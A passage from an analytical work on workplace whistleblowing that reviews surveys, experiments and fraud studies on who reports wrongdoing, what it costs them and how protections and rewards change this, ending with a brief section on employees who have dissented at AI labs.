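Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025), in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, tested whether personality predicts who reports wrongdoing. They gave 724 people, recruited online, a questionnaire on six broad traits, including honesty-humility. A week later, the participants imagined being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and sending patients home early. They chose whether to report this to someone who could act on it and, if so, whether to choose someone inside or outside the hospital. Because they had completed the questionnaire first, their choice could not have influenced their answers, as it could have in the obedience experiments.

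Fischer and Gollwitzer predicted that people high in honesty-humility would disclose more. They estimated that the odds of disclosing were 1.30 times as high for each extra point on the scale, but the plausible range ran from 0.90 to 1.88, so the trait may have had no effect. Together, the six traits explained about 3% of the variation in the decision.

They also wrongly predicted that agreeable people would prefer to report internally. People high in honesty-humility did prefer it, and this result passed a strict statistical test, although the researchers had not registered that prediction beforehand. This preference fits the theory that honest people also consider their colleagues and employer. Participants who judged the cuts more wrong were more likely to disclose them, and some evidence suggested that honesty-humility affected disclosure through this judgement. If so, honesty matters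 mostly when an employee is deciding whether something is wrong, and should matter less when the wrongdoing is obvious.

The observer's relationship to the wrongdoer made more difference than these traits. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. In each, researchers randomly assigned people to consider a wrongdoer who was either close to them or distant, then measured how willing they were to report that person. People were less willing to report someone they felt close to, such as a friend (d = -0.46, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations). With a gap of that size, the average person who considered a distant wrongdoer was more willing to report than about two-thirds of those who considered a close one.

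People were less willing to report wrongdoers they were close to, but the size of this effect varied a great deal. Among cadets at the Philippine Military Academy, it was nearly three times the average. It almost vanished in an experiment about a colleague who exaggerated how well a device detected cancer in children. The gravity of the harm does not seem to fully explain the variation, because students were very reluctant to report a relative who stole from visually impaired old people.

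Participants were also more willing to report someone at their own level than a superior (d = 0.34), and the seven experiments on this had similar results. This difference concerns the wrongdoer's rank. None of the experiments measured managers' willingness to report a subordinate, so the result does not show whether senior people are more willing to report than junior ones.

Friends at work are often at the same level, so the two effects tend to offset each other. In a corporate fraud they may add up instead, because the order comes from a superior, sometimes one the employee likes. Buford Yates at WorldCom was both Betty Vinson's superior and one of the people she worked with most closely.

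### From intention to action

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to what people intended to do than to what they did. A study of intentions may therefore overstate how well these characteristics predict action.

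There are at least two likely reasons for this. People answering a question about an imaginary case all have the same facts, so differences between them stand out more than they do among real observers, who see different wrongs in different offices. And someone who has just said in a survey that she values honesty may want her next answer to match. But Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran mostly compared one set of studies with another, so differences between the samples and the questions could also have contributed.

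In 2017, Oelrich surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current employer, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it.

His averages imply about 43% of people who had faced a real case reported it. Those who only imagined one were significantly more inclined to report. This comparison is crude because it compares a yes-or-no answer with a five-point scale. The gap was much smaller than the gap between predicted and actual reporting in the Amsterdam experiment.

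Oelrich concluded that mostly the same factors influence imaginary and real decisions, but that people underestimate how strongly. In his main model, fear of retaliation affected real decisions four times as much as imaginary ones. Compliance measures, such as training and a code of conduct, affected real decisions about twice as much. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found the opposite, and Oelrich's result is not very secure because the differences shrank or disappeared in some of his other models.

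His measure of fear is also broader than its name suggests. It combined three questions, including whether people feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly. Protection from dismissal would not change the mind of an employee who keeps quiet because she expects nothing to happen. People who stayed silent also have a reason to remember being afraid, because fear excuses their silence better than indifference does.

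### Concern for others and loyalty

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, by Dungan, Young and Waytz, is the largest analysis of reported behaviour. It used a 2010 survey in which 42,020 US federal employees took part. About one in ten had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. Of these observers, 1,764 had reported it to somebody who could act, and 1,312 had not reported it at all. Dungan and colleagues left out another 601 who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or some unspecified person. Waste made up 60% of the wrongdoing, while theft and dangers to public health or safety made up about 4% each.

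The researchers reduced 147 survey questions to fourteen scores and tested which of them distinguished the 1,764 people who reported from the 1,312 who did not. The score with the largest effect was concern for others, which combined statements about public service and about standing up for other people's rights despite ridicule. One extra point on the five-point scale, the difference between someone who is neutral about such statements and someone who agrees with them, multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32. That is a modest increase, from the overall reporting rate of 57% to 64%.

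Fischer and Gollwitzer's estimate for honesty-humility was almost the same, at 1.30, but they had far fewer participants and could not rule out chance. The two estimates are for different traits, and one concerns an imaginary hospital. Still, their similarity is a reason not to treat Fischer and Gollwitzer's result as evidence that character is irrelevant.

By contrast, the odds of reporting fell by about 12% with each extra point on the loyalty score. The theory behind this is that whistleblowers have to choose between loyalty to their own group and fairness to people outside it. An earlier study by the same three researchers found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, and that prompting participants to think about fairness increased actual reporting in an online marketplace.

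The evidence that loyalty mattered is weaker than the evidence that concern for others did. The effect was small, and became marginal once Dungan and colleagues controlled for how frequent and how costly the wrongdoing was. Their loyalty score also measured how much people would worry about getting someone into trouble, damaging the agency's reputation, spoiling relations with co-workers or seeming disloyal, which is narrower than devotion to an agency. Someone could score high out of concern for her own popularity.

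Loyalty can also encourage people to report. In another team's experiment, cited by Dungan and colleagues, prompting people to think about loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour within it. Tyler Shultz may have spoken up partly out of love for his grandfather. The effect of loyalty depends largely on whom an employee feels loyal to and whether she thinks exposing the problem would help the group.

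Federal employees who said fear of reprisal would weigh on them were less willing to report wrongdoing in an imaginary case, but no less likely to have reported a real one (the odds ratio was 1.00). Oelrich found nearly the opposite. The two surveys asked about fear differently. The federal employees said what would influence them if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, while Oelrich's respondents recalled what they had feared at the time. Federal employees who put more weight on anonymity and protection had also reported less, so we can't conclude that the risk of punishment made no difference to them.

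A more serious problem is that the federal employees described their values after they had reported wrongdoing or kept quiet. Someone may agree that she is "not afraid to go to bat for the rights of others" because she has already reported her supervisor.

Dungan and colleagues tried to deal with this in a second study. They asked 150 American workers about their values and workplaces before mentioning whistleblowing, then asked how likely they would be to report various people. Concern for others and loyalty were the only significant predictors. This solved the problem of order, but the study measured only intentions, not real behaviour.

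The same workers also rated how important each of the fourteen factors would be in someone's decision. They put concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, and rated fear of reprisal and protection from it among the most important. Dungan and colleagues infer that people underestimate the power of moral concerns. They may be right, but the workers may have been thinking of real decisions involving real bosses, while the researchers compared their ratings with answers about imaginary decisions.

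### Reports that are part of the job

The federal figures include supervisors and others who may have had a duty to report. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) separates such people out in a survey of 7,663 officials at 118 public agencies. Of all respondents, 71% had direct evidence of wrongdoing in the previous two years, and 28% had formally reported the most serious case. Only 20% had reported it outside their organisational role, and 12% had done so in a case that involved a matter of public interest, such as corruption or waste, rather than a personal grievance, such as bullying or unfair dismissal.

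The remaining 8% made role reports, so more than a quarter of all the reports came from people doing their jobs. Brown and his co-authors count someone as a role reporter if she learned of the wrongdoing only because somebody reported it to her in her official capacity, or if she is a manager and everyone she reported was below her in the hierarchy.

Role reports, which employees make because their job requires it, can make managers seem more willing to report wrongdoing than junior employees. Suppose that 100 managers and 100 junior employees see a fraud themselves, and 30 in each group report it. Another 40 managers learn of the fraud only through staff complaints, and all 40 pass the complaints on, as their job requires. A researcher who counts every report will find that 70 of 140 managers (50%) reported the fraud, compared with 30% of junior employees, even though managers who saw it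 themselves were no more likely to report it than junior employees were.

Higher positions more often come with a duty to report, which may partly explain the finding by Vadera and colleagues that whistleblowers tend to hold such positions.

Role reports can still take courage. Cynthia Cooper was doing her job when she investigated WorldCom's accounts, and she knew it might get her fired. A researcher who excludes role reports removes many routine referrals, but also some reports from people like Cooper. The best solution would be to treat reports about superiors separately, whoever makes them.

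In the book's chapter on who reports and who does not, Wortley, Cassematis and Donkin found that employees who reported wrongdoing when it was not part of their job had much the same attitudes to their work, organisation and managers as those who did not report. They were slightly more likely to be women and had been in their organisations slightly longer. They showed little sign of being embittered or quarrelsome. The researchers concluded that almost any employee might speak up or stay silent, depending on the circumstances.

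Most of the circumstances that mattered were features of the wrongdoing itself. Employees reported it more often when it was serious or frequent, when they had direct evidence and when it affected them personally. They reported it less often when several people were involved or when the wrongdoers ranked above them, as Batolas and colleagues also found for hypothetical cases. Large corporate frauds are serious, which should encourage reporting, but they also need several participants and usually the approval of someone senior, which should discourage it.

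Employees who reported wrongdoing said that confidence that someone would act mattered most, followed by knowing the procedure. Protection mattered less. Those who stayed silent mainly said they had feared reprisal or believed that nothing would happen, as some WorldCom staff had.

The differences between agencies were larger than any of the differences between people. Overall, 29% of those who had seen very or extremely serious wrongdoing did nothing. The figure was below 10% in some agencies and above 50% in at least one agency in each jurisdiction. Brown and his co-authors attribute this variation to management and culture. They are probably partly right, but the survey averaged only about 65 respondents per agency, and only some of them had seen serious wrongdoing, so chance must account for some of the extremes.

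Rates of reporting also depend heavily on what the researchers count. The Australian survey listed 38 kinds of wrongdoing, including personal grievances, which helps to explain why 71% of its respondents had seen some, compared with only a tenth of the American federal employees. The table also includes figures from a 2005 survey of American workers, cited by Vadera and colleagues, and a 2018 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, cited by Batolas and colleagues.

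| Source | Who answered | Share of observers who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dungan and colleagues | US federal employees, 2010 | 57%, or 48% if those who told only friends, co-workers and the like count as silent |
| Brown | Australian public officials, 2006–07 | About 39%, or 28% if role reports are left out |
| Oelrich | Private-sector employees in China, Germany and Russia, 2017 | About 43% |
| Vadera and colleagues, citing a 2005 survey | US employees | 52% |
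| Batolas and colleagues, citing a 2018 survey | Employees who had seen misconduct at work | About 70% |

A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and a half of employees report wrongdoing to someone with authority when it is not their job to do so. The highest figures probably include many routine reports to a supervisor about a colleague's minor misconduct, and none of them estimates how many people would report an executive.

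### Rank, age and length of service

Dungan and colleagues also added years employed, education and supervisory status to their model together, but this did not significantly improve it (p = .071). If none of the three had any effect, chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about seven times in a hundred. With a sample of about three thousand observers, the result is compatible with a small effect but hard to reconcile with a large one.

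The test may have understated the effect of rank in one way and overstated it in another. The model included how well people understood the outside bodies that deal with reports, and those who understood them better reported more. Supervisors probably know more about these bodies, so the model could have attributed some of the effect of rank to that knowledge. However, the researchers also counted role reports, which should have made supervisors look more willing to report than they were.

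Oelrich found that neither rank nor length of service predicted whether employees had reported real wrongdoing or said they would report an imaginary case, and inferred that power inside an organisation may not be decisive. But only 215 people in that part of his analysis had faced a real case, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect of either. His figures are compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 56% rise in the odds of reporting for each step up the hierarchy, and from a 26% fall to a 9% rise for each step in length of service.

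He found that older employees were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but not that they were more likely to have reported it. This may reflect sample size rather than a gap between what employees say and what they do. His two main estimates of the effect of age were similar, but four times as many people answered about imagined wrongdoing as about real wrongdoing, so the age difference in actual reporting may have been too small to detect in the smaller group.

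A British survey by the whistleblowing charity Protect found the same pattern. The Law Gazette reported that 8% of workers aged 18 to 24 said nothing would stop them raising a concern at work, compared with 22% of those aged 55 or over. The youngest workers worried most about putting other people's jobs at risk. However, trust in employers to deal with a concern properly fell with age.

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz therefore belonged to the age group that reports the least confidence about speaking up. But people of all ages tend to overestimate their courage, so the youngest workers may have answered more accurately.

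The Australian finding that reporters had served slightly longer is the most direct evidence here on length of service, and it goes against the idea that newcomers resist more. Part of it may come from the survey's two-year window. Someone who joined four months before the survey had only four months in which to see something, decide that it was wrong and report it, while her older colleagues had the full two years. (Cheung took about five months to get from her first failed control to a director's dinner table.)

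These surveys are also a weak test of the suggestion that new employees are more likely to report outside the organisation. Of the 1,764 federal employees who reported, only 87 went to an outside body without also telling someone inside. In Australia, 97% of those who reported a matter of public interest reported it internally first, and fewer than 1% ever went to the media. With so few people reporting externally, even a strong tendency among newcomers to do so would barely show in the totals.

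Federal employees were more likely to keep their reports internal if they thought their agency treated people fairly or if it had taught them about reporting. Neither concern for others nor loyalty made a significant difference. The Australians who reported outside their organisation showed more initiative and less loyalty than those who did not, but most had tried internal channels first, and being ignored may have made them less loyal.

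### People whom staff surveys miss

Almost everyone in these surveys still worked for the same employer, or at least in the same sector. A researcher surveying Theranos staff in early 2015 would have missed Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff, who had all left by then. If newcomers and people with good prospects elsewhere leave more readily after objecting, surveys of current staff will undercount resistance in those groups. Records from whistleblowing advice lines are a useful check on this because they can include people who have lost their jobs.

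Surveys of current employees miss people who have left, which also affects estimates of how often whistleblowers are punished. In Australia, 22% of those who had reported a matter of public interest said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly. Brown and his co-authors calculated that including former employees would be unlikely to raise this above 30%, even on pessimistic assumptions. That is lower than whistleblowers' memoirs suggest, though the people with the worst experiences are the hardest to count.

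More reporters named managers as responsible (18%) than co-workers (9%). Based on Monin's experiments, one would expect plenty of resentment from colleagues who had complied. Perhaps most of these reporters had no such colleagues, or people who resent a whistleblower do not always act on it.

Surveys miss some resisters who answered the questions. Researchers asked whether people had reported wrongdoing, so an employee who refused to take part in it but told nobody would count as an inactive observer. In the Amsterdam experiment, students who refused without reporting outnumbered those who reported. If the same is true of employees, surveys miss a common form of resistance. Neither Dungan and colleagues nor Oelrich included savings or job offers in their models, so their results don't show whether outside ties help.

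Nobody checked the answers against records. An employee may remember a remark to her supervisor as a report, and the supervisor may not remember it at all. People who kept quiet may decide afterwards that the problem was not very serious. That would make the link between seriousness and reporting, one of the most consistent findings in this research, look stronger than it is. Surveying people before and after they encounter wrongdoing would help, but researchers would have to follow many employees to include enough who encountered it between surveys.

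Public agencies also differ from companies, so loyalty and fear may hold back company employees more than the federal figures suggest. American federal employees can report to several official bodies, and much of what they reported was waste. Colleagues of a public servant who reports a wasteful contract may be annoyed, but they are unlikely to lose their jobs because of it. At WorldCom, by contrast, the false accounts kept up the share price and, with it, the company that employed most of the people who knew.

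Of the three main surveys of reported behaviour, only Oelrich's covered private companies. He questioned only people at firms with at least 100 employees, and asked about economic crime rather than dangers to customers. He found that rank and length of service had no clear effect, which broadly agrees with the federal result and is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to government. But the workplaces in all three surveys differ greatly from a start-up whose founder knows everyone by name and whose staff hold shares they cannot yet sell.

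## Case files, fraud records and changes in what refusal costs

People who have already lost their jobs also call advice lines. Public Concern at Work, a British charity since renamed Protect, has run one since 1993. Its advisers take notes on each call so that they can help if the person rings back. The charity and the University of Greenwich coded the notes on 1,000 people who called between August 2009 and December 2010. The charity's *Whistleblowing* (2013) reports the results.

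### What happened to people who called for advice

Of the 1,000 callers, 868 had already raised their concern with somebody by the time they rang, and the other 132 intended to. The notes therefore can't show who stays silent, but they do show what people do when a first complaint fails. On the first attempt, 91% went to someone inside the organisation, usually their line manager. Only 141 people made a third attempt, and 60% of them went to someone inside.

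Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, analysed those 868 cases and found that people tended to look for a more independent listener each time. They also cite Rothschild and Miethe, who found in interviews that managers often turned employees into "persistent resisters" by trying to discredit or punish them. If so, some of the stubbornness that biographers admire in whistleblowers comes from how their employers treated them.

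Of the 297 callers who described how managers had responded to their first attempt to raise a concern, 24% had lost their jobs, or about 8% of everyone who had raised one. The true figure must be higher, because many people called during a dispute and the charity learned the final outcome in only 62 cases.

The charity Public Concern at Work reports that employers were more likely to ignore junior staff and quicker to dismiss senior staff. Among callers who described a response to their first attempt to raise a concern, 30% of managers had lost their jobs, compared with 12% of unskilled workers. By the third attempt, the figures were 30% of managers and 60% of unskilled workers. The charity suggests that employers see senior objectors as more of a threat.

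This is plausible, but the numbers are tiny. The published percentages imply about 47 managers and 25 unskilled workers at the first attempt, so chance could have produced the gap between them, and only about five unskilled workers at the third. The 29% of executives who lost their jobs at the first attempt were apparently two people out of seven, and three of the seven said that managers had supported them. If the pattern is real, junior employees have good reason to think that speaking up will achieve nothing, while senior employees have good reason to fear for their jobs. Either belief could keep someone quiet, which may partly explain why the surveys found so little effect of rank.

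### Why so many callers were new

The advisers recorded length of service for 717 callers. Of these, 277 (39%) had worked for their employer for less than two years and 118 (16%) for more than ten. The charity's conclusions mistakenly call the under-two-years group a majority, though it was the largest of the four groups. The charity infers that new staff are more willing to speak up.

Whether they are depends on how many workers were that new. The charity compared its callers' industries with census figures but made no such comparison for length of service. The table shows how much the answer changes across the hypothetical shares of new workers in the first column.

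| If this share of workers had under two years' service | New workers called at this multiple of the rate for other workers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.6 |

So newcomers were more likely to call only if they made up less than about 39% of the workers who had seen wrongdoing. Their share of all British workers may well have been below that, but their share of witnesses could have been different. Health and social care supplied 29% of the callers but only 13% of workers in England and Wales, and the charity notes that care workers change jobs readily. If care homes have a larger share of new staff than other workplaces, using a national figure would overstate newcomers' willingness to call. On the other hand, new employees have had less time to witness wrongdoing.

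Employment law affected who called. British workers need a certain length of service before they can bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal, but the Public Interest Disclosure Act protects whistleblowers from their first day. Suppose a hospital dismisses two nurses who complained about patient safety, one after eight months in the job and the other after ten years. The longer-serving nurse can claim unfair dismissal without mentioning whistleblowing. The newer one may have no claim unless she can show she was a whistleblower, so she has much more reason to ring a charity that specialises in whistleblowing law. Both nurses were equally willing to speak up, but the newer one is more likely to appear in the data.

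Public Concern at Work considered a cruder version of this objection, that people with short service present private grievances as whistleblowing. It replied that the callers' main concerns were matters of public interest, and 74% of all the cases involved harm to people outside the workforce. That is a fair answer to the charge of misuse, but it doesn't address the case of the two nurses, who both had a real concern.

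The advisers asked about length of service partly because it matters legally, and they may have asked more carefully when a caller's job was at risk. They did not record it for 283 callers, so the share with short service could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

The charity explained the pattern by what its advisers had noticed: long-serving staff who had known about a problem for some time felt guilty by association, and this kept them quiet. Only 8% of callers said they had contributed to the wrongdoing. Callers may play down their own part, and nobody knows what share of silent colleagues had contributed. But the explanation fits the evidence from Theranos that not having taken part in the wrongdoing may matter more than being new.

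### Who exposed large American frauds

Other researchers have started from known cases and worked back to the person who exposed them. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected shareholder lawsuits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases from 1996 to 2004. Almost all of these were settled without an admission of guilt, so the frauds remain alleged. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news reports to find out who had initiated the exposure.

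The company's own management or board exposed the fraud in 64 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

This method credits whoever first exposed the fraud. For Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Cynthia Cooper is not on their list of named employees either, perhaps because WorldCom announced the fraud itself after she went to the audit committee. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the count also misses any employee who secretly tipped off a journalist or a regulator.

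They also point out that hardly any fraud can happen without several employees knowing about it, and that most of those employees are not accomplices. If so, employees knew about the fraud in most of the other 126 externally exposed cases, and none of them was the first to make it public. Some may have complained internally.

The researchers examined 27 cases of employee whistleblowing, one more than in the main count. In 17 of them the employee's name became public. At least eight of the named cases involved executives or senior finance staff, such as a corporate controller, a division's finance chief and an assistant treasurer. Only one involved a trainee. This could be because exposing an accounting fraud requires access to the accounts, so it doesn't show that finance chiefs are braver than trainees. Junior staff may also have been more careful to stay anonymous. The unnamed whistleblowers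 include unionised maintenance workers at the airline America West.

In several of the cases, people came upon the fraud from outside. At Cendant, a travel and property company, they were accounting staff integrating a newly acquired firm. One of the health-care cases involved an executive whose own company had been bought. At ICG, a telecommunications company, a newly appointed chief executive forced the firm to reveal its problems, left within months, and was running another company within a year. These people held senior posts or had long careers, but they were new to the wrongdoing. Three or four cases can't establish a rule, especially when we don't know how many accountants at newly acquired firms kept quiet.

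### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee (82%), the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or made their job significantly worse. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, said he would not come forward again. James Bingham's lawyer said Bingham, who had worked at Xerox, would never get another job in corporate America. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, moved to five towns in ten years.

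Dyck and colleagues argue that the true risk is probably even higher, because people who expected to suffer most would have said nothing. But 82% may be too high. The figure comes from only 17 cases and relies on what the employees alleged. Some of these employees may have become known because they lost their jobs and sued. Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired them for complaining or they had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos note in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that regulators had come to depend on whistleblowers without large-sample evidence of what happens to them.

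The figure is also far above the 22% who complained of bad treatment in the Australian survey. Both figures could be accurate, because most of the Australians had told a manager about a problem that their agency would survive, whereas Galatis and Bingham had helped to expose their own employers in public. The Australian figure is therefore a poor guide to the risks of going to a newspaper.

Some employees spoke up partly out of self-interest. In about a third of the named cases, the employee may have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud, as Adam Rosendorff did at Theranos.

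### Rewards for reporting

Some employees stand to gain a lot of money by exposing fraud. Rosendorff considered filing a qui tam suit against Theranos under the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the government keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues tested whether such rewards matter by comparing health care with other industries. Because the government pays for much of American health care, employees there are more likely to qualify than those in most other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere.

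Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the researchers checked some other explanations. Employees in regulated industries were no more likely to expose fraud. Employees in industries with flatter hierarchies were more likely to, probably because they could see more of what executives did, but the health-care difference was about as large after the researchers controlled for this. Rewards did not seem to produce many weak cases, since a smaller share of the lawsuits against health-care companies than of those against other companies turned out to be frivolous.

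Other factors may explain some of the gap of 27 percentage points. Doctors and nurses have professional duties that accountants at a telephone company lack, and they can see their patients. A qui tam suit also leaves a court record that names the employee, which makes it easier for a researcher to credit an employee with the exposure. Still, the gap is large, and the prospect of a share of tens of millions of dollars probably influenced some employees.

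The rewards are less attractive than they look. Three settled cases in the sample brought $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but the researchers' table lists the same name for both $35 million awards, so the often-quoted average of $46.7 million appears to rest on two people. The money took five to ten years to arrive. Outside such cases, the researchers found it hard to identify any financial gain from speaking up. Ted Beatty, the trainee, tried to profit from what he knew about the energy company Dynegy by betting against its shares and approaching an investor, a law firm, a newspaper and the government, but he got only one small consulting contract.

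### Protection from dismissal

After Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies more protection against being fired for reporting fraud. The share of cases exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. This drop is poor evidence that the protection failed, although Dyck and colleagues take it as a sign that it did. The same law pushed auditors to do more, and their share rose from 6% to 24%. When one group exposes more frauds, every other group's share falls, even if its members are as active as before. The period after the law was also short. The figures don't show that the protection encouraged anyone to report fraud, either.

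Better evidence comes from legal changes that American states made at different times. Employers there can generally fire workers for almost any reason, but many states adopted an exception that forbids firing them for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that the exception led to substantially fewer injuries and accounted for 14% of the decline in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994. Their 2022 working paper found that statutes protecting workers also helped, but only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them, which could explain why some legal protections achieve little.

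However, injury rates do not measure how many workers reported problems. Employers may have made their workplaces safer because they knew workers could now complain, in which case the law would have worked without any worker having to take the risk of complaining.

Trade unions offer another kind of protection. The economists Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang studied more than 70,000 votes on whether to form a union, held between 1985 and 2009, concentrating on the close ones. A workplace where the union won by a few votes is probably much like one where it lost by a few, so later differences are likely to be due to the union. They counted the safety inspections that followed complaints by employees. Common Dreams (2020) reported that unionised workplaces were 30% more likely to have an inspection. A union protects workers from retaliation, but it also tells them their rights and helps them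 file complaints, so the difference could be due to workers having less to fear or to their knowing what to do and having allies.

### Does a softer landing produce more reports?

Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, isolated the cost of losing a job by studying large increases in unemployment benefits. These increases make dismissal less expensive for employees but don't tell them how to complain or give them an ally. The researchers counted the safety complaints that employees at individual workplaces filed with the regulator and found that complaints rose when benefits did.

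When benefits rose, violations and penalties rose along with complaints, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. Complaints rose mainly at companies that seemed more likely to retaliate, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. This is the study's best evidence for its explanation. Stricter regulators, or workers who had become more assertive for other reasons, could also have increased complaints, but there is no clear reason why either would have done so mainly where people had most to fear.

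An earlier version, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No state has such a law, so the figure is a rough guide extrapolated from the effect of more generous benefits. If the estimate held and 30 of every 100 witnesses reported wrongdoing before the law, about 41 would do so afterwards, and the other 59 would still say nothing even though their jobs were safe. Some would presumably fear other punishments, such as colleagues shunning them. Others may not know where to report, or may doubt that it would do any good. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes or unsure whether regulators will investigate.

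Unemployment benefits generally go to people who lose their jobs, not to those who resign, so they lower the cost of dismissal without making it easier to leave quietly. This makes them a good test of whether the cost of dismissal keeps people silent, and it seems that it does. A booming job market would not necessarily encourage people to speak up in the same way, because it also makes it easier to leave quietly.

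The researchers counted complaints per workplace, so they can't say which employees filed them or whether people with few savings responded most. Safety complaints also differ from fraud reports because a worker who complains about an unguarded machine may be protecting her own hand, a reason to speak that Betty Vinson didn't have.

### Shares that tie employees to the company

Pay can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it is valuable only if the share price rises. Employees usually have to stay for several years before their options or shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Someone who exposes a fraud may therefore be dismissed and lose whatever hasn't vested, while the rest becomes worthless.

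In theory, owning shares could also have the opposite effect. Shareholders are the victims of most accounting frauds, so an employee who owns shares might want to stop one early. Dyck and colleagues briefly tested this by treating employees with large option holdings (an average of more than $6,699 each) as if they had the same motives as investors, but this did not help them predict who exposed a fraud. However, they were looking for signs that shares encourage reporting, and a company-wide average is weak evidence about the person who saw the false entry.

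In 2016 Call, Kedia and Rajgopal reported that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while they were misstating their accounts, and that those which granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. This pattern would appear if executives were buying silence, or if employees with options kept quiet without anyone intending it. But companies choose how many options to grant. A fast-growing company that is short of cash might pay its staff in options and also be tempted to inflate its results. Employees who believe in such a company may accept more options and notice fewer problems. The study shows a correlation between options and silence among these companies, which is weaker evidence than that on unemployment benefits, where the change came from outside the firm.

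### An illustration of what dismissal costs

Sussek writes that people generally withhold information when they expect the consequences of disclosing it to be worse than they are willing or able to bear. A person can be willing to bear them but not able to, or the reverse, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Anna and Ben have the same job at the same company, earn $8,000 a month, spend $5,000 a month, and have found the same fraud. Each would face a 25% chance of dismissal for reporting it. They differ only in their savings, their job prospects and their unvested shares.

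| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Time needed to find an equally good job | 2 months | 8 months |
| Pay lost in that time | $16,000 | $64,000 |
| Unvested shares lost | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Total loss if dismissed | $36,000 | $184,000 |
| Expected loss (25% of the total) | $9,000 | $46,000 |
| Living costs that savings would not cover | None | $30,000 |

Ben's expected loss is about five times Anna's. Even if Anna were certain to lose her job, she would lose less than Ben's expected loss from a one-in-four chance of losing his. An observer who saw only that Anna reported the fraud and Ben did not might conclude that Anna had more integrity.

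The expected loss leaves out Ben's savings, which matter because he would run out of money after two months and have to borrow, sell something or take a worse job. An employee in his position might avoid a risk that looks acceptable on average because he could not afford the bad outcome.

Now suppose both could claim unemployment benefits of $2,000 a month for up to six months. Ben's expected loss would fall only from $46,000 to $43,000, because most of it comes from the shares. But the living costs he couldn't cover would fall from $30,000 to $18,000. If the company had to let him keep his shares after a dismissal, his expected loss would fall to $16,000. Better benefits would probably do less for employees with large shareholdings than they did for the workers in Heese and Perez-Cavazos's study.

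The report could also expose the fraud and make the shares worthless, whether or not the company fired anyone. If the chance of that were 50%, Ben's expected loss would rise to $91,000 and Anna's to $16,500. But the fraud might come out anyway before the shares vest, in which case Ben would be protecting money he was never going to receive. People who have waited years for their shares to vest may find that hard to believe.

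A reward changes the expected payoff but may not change the decision. A 1% chance of $10 million has an expected value of $100,000, more than twice Ben's original expected loss. But if he won, he might wait five or ten years for the money, and his savings would last two months.

Anna could also find a new job and then resign without telling anyone why, an option the table leaves out. She would lose $20,000 in shares and little else.

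## Who has refused, resigned or spoken out at AI labs

Most employees who have publicly opposed AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have done so by resigning and explaining why. Very few have claimed that their employer broke the law or ordered them to do something wrong. They mainly object to how fast the labs are building systems that many of the labs' own staff consider dangerous.

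### Dissent over policy

A policy dissenter is an employee who objects to a decision the company is legally free to make, such as how soon to train a larger model. Erika Cheung could point to failed controls at Theranos, but a researcher who thinks her lab is moving too fast has only a forecast, and colleagues who have seen the same test results may make a different one.

There is no sharp line between a risky strategy and wrongdoing. Dangerous conduct can be wrong even where no law forbids it, and some dissenters think building AI far more capable than people is among the most dangerous things a company can do. But saying that everyone who stays at a lab is going along with wrongdoing assumes the dissenters are right, which is what the two groups disagree about. A broken safety promise is closer to ordinary wrongdoing than a risky strategy is, because colleagues can compare what the company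 said with what it did.

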